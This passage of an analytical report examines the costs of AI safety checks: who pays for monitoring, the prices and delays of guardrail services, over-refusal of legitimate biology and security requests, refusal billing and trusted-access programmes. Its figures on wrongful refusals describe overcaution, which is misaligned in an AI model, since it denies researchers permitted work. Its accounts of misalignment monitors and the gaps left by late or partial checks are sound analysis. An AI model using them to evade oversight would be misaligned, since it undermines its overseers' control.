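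Taken most broadly, the statement would mean that monitoring will never affect what customers pay or what service they get, which OpenAI cannot guarantee. If customers bear none of the cost, the company's owners do, and The Next Web notes that OpenAI does not expect to make a profit before 2030.

OpenAI's margins give some idea of how much of the cost of monitoring it could absorb. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. At 70%, OpenAI spends 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on running those models. A monitor that added 20% to this expense would cost another 6 cents and reduce the margin to 64%. Raising prices by 6% would recover the money if OpenAI lost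 no customers. At the pass-through rates of 50% to 83% in the previous section, prices would rise by 3% to 5%.

OpenAI reportedly gained 18 points of margin in ten months, so it could have lost 6 points to this overhead in 2025 and still reported a better margin than the year before. It could therefore plausibly keep its prices unchanged for a while, though the 2025 figure may not describe its business now.

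The cost of internal monitoring would come out of the research budget. It would not affect the compute margin, which counts only the cost of serving paying users. Outsiders have even less information about the research budget than about the margin.

The statement refers to internal research, but *Exstill* reports that OpenAI has since added misalignment monitoring to all tool use by Astra in its external deployment, and that OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant. This monitoring looks for signs that a model is acting against its instructions or its developer's intentions. Because the external deployment serves customers, a promise about the cost of internal research doesn't obviously cover it, so OpenAI could charge for this monitoring without breaking its promise.

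Even if OpenAI passed on the full cost of monitoring, it would explain only a small part of Astra's higher price. AWS lists the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at $5.50 per million input tokens and $33 per million output tokens, so the exchange that costs 2 cents on Astra costs about 1.3 cents on Sol. If Astra's running costs were 30% of its price, a monitor that cost 20% of that amount would add 0.12 cents per exchange, about a sixth of the difference. Astra is also a more capable model, and buyers would probably pay more for it even without monitoring.

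Users may also bear the cost of monitoring through lower usage limits. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a subscriber who used the plan to its limits could cost the company $14,000. An extra 20% would be $2,800, fourteen times the subscription fee. A slightly lower limit would offset that, but no plausible price rise would. At the end of September, *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) linked a change in OpenAI's plans to scarce computing and the expense of always-on assistants. Monitoring uses some of the same scarce processors, but its contribution cannot be separated from that of the assistants.

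OpenAI's investors probably bear most of the cost of internal monitoring for now. Customers will probably bear part of the cost of monitoring their own traffic, through launch prices and usage limits, which is consistent with the reported statement. To check this, an outsider would need OpenAI's cost per token with and without the monitor, and the date it extended monitoring to each product.

### Checks that deployers buy or run themselves

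Many deployers add their own checks because the developer's classifiers guard mainly against serious misuse and may not cover a deployer's narrower concerns. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. These checks have public prices and are billed to the deployer.

AWS sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. Its content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 *text units*, each of up to 1,000 characters. A filter for topics the deployer wants to avoid costs another $0.15, one for personal information costs $0.10, and simple word filters are free. Through a newer interface, content filtering costs $0.07 and a separate check for attempts to manipulate the model costs $0.08.

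Microsoft's equivalent is Azure AI Content Safety. *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* lists a similar unit, the text record of up to 1,000 characters, and a free tier of 5,000 records a month. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to managing Azure costs, gives the standard price as $0.38 per 1,000 records.

Google Cloud's Model Armor is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million. It works with other companies' models as well as Google's own. Subscribers to Google's Gemini Enterprise app pay for its checks through their subscription, with no separate charge.

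OpenAI has long offered its moderation endpoint, a classifier for harmful text and images, free of charge. It has to cover the cost of running the classifier with revenue from other products or with investors' money, so some of the people paying for the free checks may never use them.

A deployer can also use a safety model that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a policy the deployer writes. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists two companies that host the smaller version, at $0.07 to $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.20 to $0.30 per million output tokens. AWS charges $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, also per million tokens, for the larger version.

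Prices for ready-made filters have fallen sharply. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gave a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 text records, about twice the current price. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (AWS, 2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters to today's $0.15, so they had also cost $0.75. Deployers have clearly received much of the benefit, at least from AWS. The two companies' prices have since diverged, which suggests that customers don't switch filters over a fraction of a cent.

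### One workload, several prices

Suppose the tutoring company handles a million exchanges a month on Astra, each with a 500-token question and a 300-token answer. Its monthly model bill is $20,000. At about four characters per token, each question has 2,000 characters and each answer 1,200. AWS and Microsoft round up, so each would count two units for the question and two for the answer.

For the open safety models and for Astra as a checker, the table assumes one check per exchange, with a 1,000-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning.

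| Check | Monthly cost | Share of the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | $0 | 0% |
| Google Model Armor | $80 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, hosted | $166–$195 | 0.8–1.0% |
| Bedrock content filter, newer interface | $280 | 1.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, hosted | $390 | 2.0% |
| Bedrock content filters, standard | $600 | 3.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | $1,520 | 7.6% |
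| Own 8-billion-parameter model on rented processors | $4,940 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra checking every exchange | $28,000 | 140% |

The cheapest check isn't necessarily the best value, because these services detect different things and their prices don't measure how much harm each one catches. A deployer also pays more for several checks. Adding the topic filter to the standard Bedrock content filters doubles the cost to $1,200.

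Some of the differences come from the billing rules. AWS and Microsoft bill the 3,200 characters in each exchange as 4,000, so rounding accounts for a fifth of the charge. That share can be larger for short messages. In AWS's example of a support chatbot, checking a 200-character question costs as much as checking a 1,000-character one. With an open model, the cost depends more on the length of the policy than on the length of the message. If the tutoring company's policy grew from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the cost of the cheapest hosted check would rise from $166 to $446.

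At this scale, running its own small model would cost the tutoring company more than any of the ready-made filters or hosted safety models, because it would pay for processors even when no students were asking questions. AWS charges $0.05718 per unit per minute to host an imported model and says that a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters needs two units, so running one copy all month costs about $4,940. If one copy could handle the traffic, the company would need around 8 million exchanges a month for its own model to be cheaper than Bedrock's standard content filters, and about 30 million for it to be cheaper than the least expensive hosted safety model.

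AWS stops charging for processors after five minutes without a request. A service used only eight hours on each of 22 working days would cost about $1,200 instead, although the first user after a break might wait tens of seconds for the model to start. The company would also need someone to maintain the model. Eight hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour costs $480, more than a month of hosted checks on either open safety model.

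For the tutoring company, even Azure's filters add only about 0.15 cents to each exchange, which the company may well absorb. The cost can be much higher for agents because they read so much. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 tokens of documents (about 200,000 characters) for one task. Reading them with Astra costs 50 cents. Checking them adds half a cent with Model Armor, 3 cents with Bedrock's standard content filters and 7.6 cents with Azure.

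A deployer facing that bill can save money by checking less. Turbo360 suggests shortening long texts before sending them to the filter, reusing the results for identical texts, and checking for manipulation only in text that users control. Reusing results reduces protection only slightly. Shortening a document is riskier because the filter doesn't check the part left out. The deployer keeps the savings, but its users or someone else may suffer the harm.

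## The cost of waiting for safety checks

A safety check takes time as well as computing power. It can run before the model starts its answer, while the model is writing, or after the user has received the answer. Running the check later makes the product faster, but by the time it finds a problem, the harmful text or action may already have hurt someone.

### Before the answer starts

If a safety check has to finish before the model starts answering, every user waits, including the great majority whose requests are harmless. In return, nobody sees an answer to a request the check blocks, and the deployer doesn't pay to generate one.

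A deployer can hide this wait by starting the check and the model together. If the check takes 70 milliseconds (ms) and the model needs 500 ms to produce its first word, the check adds no delay for the user. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents does this by default. However, the model may already have spent tokens or used tools when the check fails. The deployer pays for the wasted tokens, and if the agent has already sent an email, the recipient has to deal with it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends finishing the check before the agent starts if running them together would be too costly or risky.

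A safety check that runs before the model responds can examine only the request, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but it can still prevent a lot of harm. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) compared several defences on 599 AI-generated video streams. A filter that read only the prompts blocked 366 of 374 unsafe ones and none of the 225 harmless ones, and the eight it missed produced no harmful video. The most accurate check of the video itself let through an average of 0.91 harmful frames when it ran on every chunk, and 2.35 when it did a fifteenth of the work. People who disguise their requests would probably get past a prompt filter more often.

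When a check blocks a request and a fallback model takes over, the user waits for both attempts. Anthropic tells customers that the time before the first data arrives includes the declined attempt. To avoid repeating that delay, its system normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

### While the model is writing

By default, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services hold back each chunk of an answer until a filter has checked it. The text arrives in bursts, and every user waits briefly several times per answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this mode as slower but more accurate.

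A fast enough check can instead finish before the model writes its next token, so the user hardly waits. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 3.7 ms per decision for a small monitor, while the models it guarded took 9.8 ms (8 billion parameters) and 99.2 ms (70 billion) to write each token. A slower main model leaves more time for the check.

Other designs slow the model down. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that checking every token added 24 ms before the first token and about 2.3 ms for each one after that. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the total time rose from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. Someone reading along would barely notice, because even the slower version produced 47 tokens a second, far faster than people read. A program that needs the complete answer before it can continue would wait the full 2.4 seconds longer.

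OpenAI's design for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra makes fewer people wait. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, classifiers track the model's internal activity, and the system pauses a response only if that activity suggests that harmful content is coming. A separate check then determines whether the response continues.

Checks during streaming have to judge unfinished text. *SentGuard* (2026), a system that checks answers sentence by sentence, detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. A user could already have read those sentences, and would see more than two sentences of the other 9.5%. The system also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes such mistakes partly to the missing later text. For example, an answer about a poison may look dangerous until it gets to the first aid. Waiting for more text would help make the check more accurate,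 but it would also delay the answer.

### After delivery

Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter, which shows text immediately and checks it afterwards. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. The tutoring company's typical answer is about 1,200 characters long, so a student could read most of a bad answer before the warning came.

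A deployer that uses Microsoft's faster mode has to write software that removes text from the screen when the filter flags it late. The deployer also takes on some legal risk, because Microsoft's promise to cover customers against copyright claims may not apply to that text. Microsoft suggests the faster mode for internal programming tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. When Microsoft announced the faster mode in 2023, only approved customers could use it, but now any customer can.

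OpenAI likewise runs its Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some circumstances to keep its service fast, while retaining the ability to step in.

Late checks can prevent some harms better than others. OpenAI expects someone trying to build a biological weapon to need repeated help over many steps, so it worries less about one dangerous answer getting past one layer of defence. A late check could still get that person banned before their next question. It would help much less if a distressed user had just read encouragement to hurt themselves, or if an agent had already deleted someone's files.

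### The average delay and who bears it

Two-stage screening keeps the average delay short by sending few requests to the slow check:

average delay = first-stage time + (share escalated × second-stage time)

Suppose the first stage of a safety check adds 20 ms to every request and the second adds another 800 ms to 5% of them. The average delay is 20 + (0.05 × 800) = 60 ms, but of every 100 requests, 95 are delayed by 20 ms and five by 820 ms. Those five account for 68% of the total delay.

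The slow requests often come from the same people, because a biology student or a security engineer is more likely than most users to trigger the second stage. When GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warned that accounts with many flagged requests might temporarily face extra checks on every request, even on unrelated subjects. A later version of the page omits this warning. In its API documentation, OpenAI describes delayed streaming as a first, milder response to a user who may be breaking its policies. An innocent user under suspicion therefore loses much more time than the average user.

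### How long real checks take

A check that only answers yes or no usually takes tens of milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes one that Uber runs on users' requests and on its AI agents' final replies. Its model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and outputs a single token. On one accelerator (a processor for AI work), with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the median check took 19 to 25 ms and 90% finished within about 61 ms. These times exclude network delays, and a user whose request passes the first check waits again while the reply is checked.

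The same tests show how a company can spend less on computing by making its users wait longer. When one accelerator handled 50 requests a second instead of 5, the hardware cost per check fell by about 90%, but the time within which 99% of checks finished rose from 77 to 104 ms. Uber also keeps its service fast by rejecting prompts over the length limit, about 2.1% of its traffic. This puts some of the burden on people with unusually long exchanges, for the benefit of other users.

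Reasoning makes a safety check much slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a model that argues for both a harmless and a harmful reading of a prompt before it decides. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the model averaged 664 ms per prompt over 500 prompts, compared with 67 ms without the reasoning. If a developer ran the faster version on every request, then the reasoning version on 5% of them, the average delay would be about 100 ms.

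Explanations take time too, but users don't have to wait for them. In *RealGuard* (2026), models with 1 to 8 billion parameters took 29 to 68 ms to classify an input directly. Producing an explanation for auditors added 218 to 245 ms to the system's own check. *Protect* (2025) describes a system that sends its verdict first, after a median of 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images, and delivers the explanation later.

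Even a simple check can occasionally be slow. One version of *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median delay of 41 ms and a mean of 53 ms, but a 99th percentile of 326 ms. All these systems ran under different conditions, so the figures show a general range but can't be used to rank them.

### Agents that make hundreds of calls

An agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task, and if each call depends on the result of the last, the delays add up. The table applies the illustrative times above to a task with 300 calls in sequence.

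| | No call escalated | 5% escalated | Every call escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay per call | 20 ms | 60 ms | 820 ms |
| Total delay for 300 calls | 6 seconds | 18 seconds | 4 minutes 6 seconds |

If the model takes five seconds per call, the task takes 25 minutes without checks. Checks that add 18 seconds make it about 1% longer, but an agent on a flagged account would take 16% longer.

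Running calls in parallel helps less than one might expect. If an agent sends 20 calls at once and needs all the answers before it can continue, it has to wait for the slowest check. Assuming escalations are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 goes to the second stage, so the average delay for that step is about 530 ms rather than 60 ms.

Deployers can reduce the delay by checking fewer steps. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. Tool checks run whenever an agent uses the tool. Uber's system checks the request and the final reply but none of the actions in between. With this approach, a 300-call task has two waits instead of 300, but the checks can't stop a harmful action partway through the task.

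A mistaken stop can delay a task far longer than all the checks together. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

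If a monitor wrongly stops one call in 10,000, it will interrupt about 3% of 300-call tasks. If the agent works overnight and nobody notices a stop for eight hours, these interruptions add an average of about 14 minutes per task, while the checks themselves add 18 seconds.

### Does delay drive users away?

In 2009 Google reported that deliberately slowing its search results by 100 to 400 ms reduced searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%. If AI users reacted the same way, an average delay of 60 ms would reduce use by roughly 0.1%.

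That figure may not apply well to AI products. People expect search results almost immediately, but they are used to chatbots taking several seconds, and they can start reading an answer while the model is still writing it. A pause would probably bother someone talking to a voice assistant more, and someone who leaves an agent to work overnight much less. We also can't tell from Google's experiments how users would react to an extra 820 ms on every request, which is twice the longest delay in that range.

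The evidence from AI products is less direct. Pal and colleagues set a target of under 100 ms for 90% of checks, assuming that users won't notice a delay that is a small enough fraction of the total response time. They didn't measure whether slower checks drove users away. Developers do seem to care about delay, though. Some whose text arrived slowly and in big chunks reported fixing the problem by switching to Microsoft's asynchronous filter, a solution that AI SDK passes on in its troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*. Those developers gave up some protection for speed, but the page doesn't show whether they would otherwise have lost customers.

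Delay can matter even if no users leave. At an average of 60 ms per exchange, the tutoring company's million monthly exchanges would add almost 17 hours to its students' total waiting time. If their time were worth $60 an hour, the loss would be $1,000 a month, more than most of the ready-made filters in the earlier comparison cost. This probably overstates the loss, because an extra 20 ms is too short to be of much use to anyone. The tutoring company bears none of the loss unless students use the service less or become less willing to pay, so it has little reason to choose a faster filter that costs more.

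## Harmless requests that are refused

A customer can pay twice for a wrongly refused request, once for the blocked attempt and again for the retry on a fallback model. The refusal can also lead to a weaker answer, wasted staff time or an abandoned task. Only the two charges appear on a bill, and they are often smaller than the other losses.

### How often it happens

Anthropic has published refusal rates for two generations of its classifiers. The first increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. The later two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 per million.

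These averages cover all kinds of requests, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous subjects. Suppose all the wrongful refusals fall on 1% of traffic, mostly from biologists and chemists. The newer system's overall rate of 0.05% would then be 5% for that group, and the older system's rate would be 38%. A member of the group who sends 40 requests a day would get about two refusals a day with the newer system and about 15 with the older one. An agent making 300 calls on that person's behalf would almost certainly get at least one.

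The 1% is an invented figure, but biologists did fare much worse than average in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The improvement mainly helps students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

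Anthropic didn't wait for a more precise classifier because that would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists therefore bore much of the burden of giving everyone else earlier access. They didn't lose much compared with a delay, because they could use Opus either way, but they got a much worse product than other customers paying the same price.

Security researchers have a similar problem. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that Fable can assist with routine security tasks but that users should expect high fallback rates. Even the older Opus models refuse a lot of this work. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the programming tool Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that most prompts to Opus 4.8 ended in a refusal. One post can't show how common this is, since people whose requests go through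 have no reason to complain.

Many refusals of harmless requests don't count as errors by Anthropic's definition. The company wants its biology classifier to catch *dual-use* research, meaning work that could serve good or bad ends, whatever the researcher's purpose. If the classifier blocks a chemist who is designing an ordinary medicine, it has done what Anthropic trained it to do. The measured false-positive rate could therefore be very low even if chemists can't use the model for their jobs.

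People outside these fields also get refusals, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A patent lawyer could trigger a refusal by uploading a client's description of a toxin.

### What Anthropic charges for a refusal

In June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic did not charge for input on any of its production models when a classifier blocked a request before the model had produced any output. By September, Anthropic had started charging for such refusals in three categories.

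| Reason for the refusal | Charged if it comes before any output? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, such as malware | No |
| Biology, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| Other harms, or no named category | No |

Anthropic gives two reasons. It wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, in which someone sends thousands of variations of a forbidden request until one works. It also says it measures few false positives in these three categories. The help page instead describes them as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. A category can have few false positives but a high rate of them if few people ask about the subject. Anthropic gives no figures for the number or the rate, and says the list may change as it measures more.

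Two of the three categories protect Anthropic's business at least as directly as they protect the public. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models, and copying a model's reasoning is one way to train a competitor. Customers doing ordinary machine-learning work can therefore have harmless requests refused, partly to protect Anthropic from competition.

Developers often ask a model to fill in a field called "reasoning" before it answers, which can also trigger a refusal in the reasoning category. Anthropic lists this among the usual triggers. If the tutoring company did this with its 500-token questions, each refusal would cost 0.4 cents at $8 per million input tokens, the price of the new Claude Fable 5.2. Overnight, 10,000 refusals would cost $40, but the company would lose much more from leaving the questions unanswered. Anthropic recommends no fallback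 model for this category, so an engineer has to rewrite the prompt.

If the classifier stops a response partway through, the customer pays normal rates for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. This part of the rules is older, as Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a guide for Claude 4 models, already warned customers that they would pay for output up to the refusal.

What the customer gets for that money depends on how the request is set up. If the answer is streaming and Anthropic's system handles the fallback, the second model continues from the first model's unfinished text. If the customer has asked to receive the answer all at once, the second model starts again, and the customer pays for the first model's text without seeing it.

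### One refused request with a long cached prompt

The retry can cost far more than the refusal. A company that asks many questions about the same documents usually caches them to save money, but each model has its own cache. When a request moves from Fable to Opus, Opus has to process all the documents without a cache. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the standard input price to store them for five minutes. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* calls this a double charge, because the customer has already paid to store the same text for the first model.

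A *fallback credit* removes that charge. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the refusal comes with a code that the customer's software sends back with the retry. Anthropic then bills the text Fable had cached as if Opus had cached it too, at the much lower price for reading from a cache. The credit doesn't refund the refused attempt, and the customer still pays for Opus's answer.

Suppose a drug company has 200,000 tokens of documents in Fable 5.2's cache. A scientist adds a 1,000-token question about toxicity, the biology classifier blocks it before any output, and Opus 5 writes a 2,000-token answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices per million tokens as $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for reading from the cache. Opus 5 costs $5 for input, $25 for output, $6.25 for writing to the cache and $0.50 for reading from it. The example assumes the rules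 for Fable 5.1 also apply to 5.2.

| | Without credit | With credit |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempt: reading the cache | 4.0¢ | 4.0¢ |
| Refused attempt: the question | 0.8¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Retry: the cached documents | 125.0¢ | 10.0¢ |
| Retry: the question | 0.5¢ | 0.5¢ |
| Retry: the answer | 5.0¢ | 5.0¢ |
| **Total** | **135.3¢** | **20.3¢** |

The credit saves the customer $1.15, or 85% of the bill. The charge for the refusal is only 4.8 cents. Under the June rules, the customer wouldn't have paid that charge, and the total with the credit would have been 15.5 cents.

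If Fable had answered, the scientist's question would have cost 12.8 cents. The company therefore pays 7.5 cents more for an answer from a weaker model, even with the credit, partly because reading from Opus 5's cache costs more than twice as much as reading from Fable 5.2's. Anthropic doesn't necessarily profit from this, since it has to process 200,000 tokens on a second model and waives most of the usual charge.

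With short prompts, the customer pays slightly less after a refusal. A 500-token question with a 300-token answer costs 1.6 cents on Fable 5.2. A billed biology refusal followed by an answer from Opus 5 costs 1.4 cents.

Customers who use Anthropic's fallback system get the credit automatically. Those who write their own retry software must use the credit within five minutes and send the same instructions, messages and tools again. They lose it if an employee spends ten minutes deciding whether to accept a weaker model, or rewords the question to be less alarming. There is no credit for refusals by the small Claude Haiku 5.5 model or in the half-price batch service, which processes large numbers of requests together.

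The credit also covers only the move to the second model. If the scientist goes back to Fable an hour later, its five-minute cache will have expired. Storing the documents again would cost $2.00 at the usual rate of 1.25 times the input price, as listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

### Costs that don't appear on the bill

The difference in quality between the two models can matter much more than these charges. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 completed 74.6% of tasks on a test of scientific work by AI agents, while Opus 5.5 completed 58.7%. Biology requests go to the older Opus 5, which probably does no better than Opus 5.5. Classifiers don't typically block the kinds of tasks in that test, so the gap is only a rough guide.

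If the drug company's question were part of a task worth $100, the lower chance of success would cost about $15.90. If the scientist also spent three minutes finding out what happened, at $60 an hour, that would add $3. The example also assumes that one person in 20 abandons the task after a refusal.

| Cost of one refusal | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens billed for the refused attempt | $0.05 |
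| Retry, compared with an answer from Fable | $0.03 |
| Weaker answer | $15.90 |
| Staff time | $3.00 |
| Abandoned work | $2.90 |

These add up to almost $22, but less than 8 cents of that appears on the bill. The loss would be much smaller for someone asking a casual question, perhaps only annoyance.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Fable 5 initially downgraded some requests without telling users. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to notify them. Without a notice, a user who received a weaker answer might have blamed their own question or concluded that Fable was a poor model, and would have had no reason to ask for the block to be lifted.

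Deployers also spend engineering time on refusals. In Anthropic's apps, refused requests go to a fallback model automatically, but API customers have to set this up separately for every part of their software that sends requests, including any agents that other agents start. Anthropic also sends a refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so a deployer whose software only watches for errors won't notice that its customers are getting nothing. Deployers also have to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the requests the first model wrongly refuses, because if too many arrive at once, they exceed the rate limit and users get the refusals after all.

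OpenAI's customers also have work to do when the company blocks their legitimate requests. It advises them to narrow the question and leave out unnecessary detail. If the blocks continue, they can send its support staff the exact message, the time, the model and a description of the task.

Wrongly blocking a person does more harm than wrongly refusing a single request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the company may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and says customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day restriction ends. If the tutoring company lost access for seven days, it would miss about 230,000 of its million monthly exchanges. For what it considers high-confidence violations, often in biology or chemistry, OpenAI blocks the code that identifies the individual user, and it says it currently can't unblock one. A student blocked by mistake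 would then depend on the tutoring company to restore access, although OpenAI also asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

### What Google and OpenAI charge

Neither company has published rules as detailed as Anthropic's. According to a copy of Google's Gemini billing FAQ hosted by Apidog, a developer tools company, Google doesn't charge for tokens when a request fails with a 400 error (a faulty request) or a 500 error (a server problem), but it still counts the request against the customer's quota. This rule doesn't clearly cover safety blocks, because Gemini can report a block in an ordinary response instead of an error. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a forum post, a customer using Google's video model Veo asked whether safety blocks are billed, after finding no answer in the documentation.

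Another user claims that Google has begun charging for refusals that used to be free. In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, the user writes that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts without using any tokens. The user says Gemini 3.1 Pro instead adds hidden safety instructions to the prompt, reasons about the request and writes its own refusal, and that the customer pays for all of it. Google hasn't replied in the thread.

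Any developer could plausibly start charging for refusals without changing its billing rules if it relied less on classifiers and more on the model's own judgement. A model can refuse without a classifier by writing "I can't help with that", and companies bill that text like any other output. The customer would also pay for any reasoning the model did before it refused.

OpenAI's guides describe delays, errors and suspended accounts, but they don't cover whether customers pay for blocked requests. One user of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, reported in *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?* that the company had taken prepaid credits for requests its filter rejected almost immediately. This one report doesn't establish OpenAI's policy, and video credits may work differently from tokens.

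Anthropic has the clearest rules of the three companies, which also makes it the easiest to criticise. Its customers can at least see each attempt and its tokens in the record that comes with every response.

### Trusted access

Developers have started to offer *trusted-access programmes*, which let approved customers use models with looser safety checks. Customers spend time and money on identity checks and paperwork at the start and should then get fewer refusals.

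The most detailed public rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October has had three levels.

| Level | Intended for | Target waiting time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security staff and individual researchers | Two days | Identity or business check; a second proof of identity at login and weekly replacement of access keys for organisations |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks | Two weeks, currently longer | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of professional standing; up to 75 users |
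| Specialized | Teams that test systems such as power grids | None | Also managed devices and a review involving the US government; up to 25 users |

Individuals may have to show a government ID and take a selfie. From December 15, the Defense level also bans long-lived access keys, so some customers will have to change how their software logs in. Organisations at the higher levels also have to watch their user numbers, because if they exceed the limit in Anthropic's developer console, everyone loses access until the organisation is back under it.

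OpenAI has similar requirements. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals applying to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme must pass a government ID check. OpenAI says they also need a paid plan and a physical security key. Both companies have programmes for biologists too, and OpenAI's requires applicants to describe their organisation and intended use.

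Whether applying is worthwhile depends on how many refusals it prevents and how many people one application covers. Suppose the application and the necessary security changes take 40 hours at $60 an hour, or $2,400. At the same rate, a firm with ten testers who each lose ten minutes a day to refusals loses $100 a day, so it recovers the cost in 24 working days if the refusals stop entirely. A firm with one tester would need almost a year. Larger firms also tend to have many of the required security controls already.

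Some honest customers can't get approval under Anthropic's programme for reducing refusals. A small testing firm without one of the usual industry credentials must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems unless the customer applies separately for each service it sells. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, so a deployer selling a security chatbot can't use the programme for its users.

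Experiences of the application process vary widely. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a case from before the October changes in which Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them about three hours later. The newsletter concludes that the block was right because the system had no information about the researcher. Another researcher, who says Anthropic approved them instantly, reported in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that OpenAI rejected them even though they had passed its ID check, and that its support staff couldn't help. The Cursor user with the blocked prompts couldn't apply through Cursor. A reply on the forum said the option was coming, first for enterprise customers.

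Anthropic warns that approved customers may still run into refusals. Most also have to let the company keep their data so that it can look for misuse, which can be a serious drawback for a firm handling its clients' secrets. But a trusted-access programme gives the developer information that no classifier can get from the text of a request, since a penetration tester and a thief may ask exactly the same question.

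### Should customers pay for refusals?

The best argument for billing for refused requests is that somebody has to pay for the computing. If refusals are free, an attacker can send a million forbidden requests, and Anthropic's owners or its other customers pay for processing them. At Fable 5.2's price, a million 1,000-token requests refused in a billed category would cost the attacker $8,000. An honest customer with two refusals of that size a day would pay about 50 cents a month for them.

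$8,000 is a weak deterrent, though. It might stop a teenager, but a government with a biological weapons programme, one of the threats Anthropic describes, could easily afford it. Attackers can also pay with stolen cards or use other people's accounts. Rate limits and account bans probably do more to stop them, and both apply even when users aren't charged for refused requests.

The charge also depends on the length of the prompt, not on how suspicious the customer's behaviour is. The drug company's one refused question is honest but comes with a large set of documents, so the company pays 4.8 cents for it. An attacker trying to break the classifier pays 0.8 cents for each 1,000-token attempt, a sixth as much.

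The objection that customers shouldn't pay for the seller's errors is practical as well as moral. Anthropic trains the classifiers and chooses how strict they are, so it can reduce false positives and its customers mostly can't. When refusals are free, Anthropic bears the computing cost of each mistake, which gives it some reason to make fewer. Billing customers for refusals removes that reason. The effect is probably small, because annoyed customers are a much bigger threat to Anthropic than a few cents of wasted computing.

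Anthropic has partly accepted the objection, since it doesn't charge in cybersecurity, where it tells users to expect frequent fallbacks. It seems reasonable for the seller to bear the token cost where its classifier often makes mistakes, and for the customer to bear it where mistakes are rare. This principle works less well in biology, where the low false-positive count leaves out the researchers whom Anthropic blocks on purpose. These researchers pay for refusals of harmless work whether the classifier made a mistake or worked as intended.

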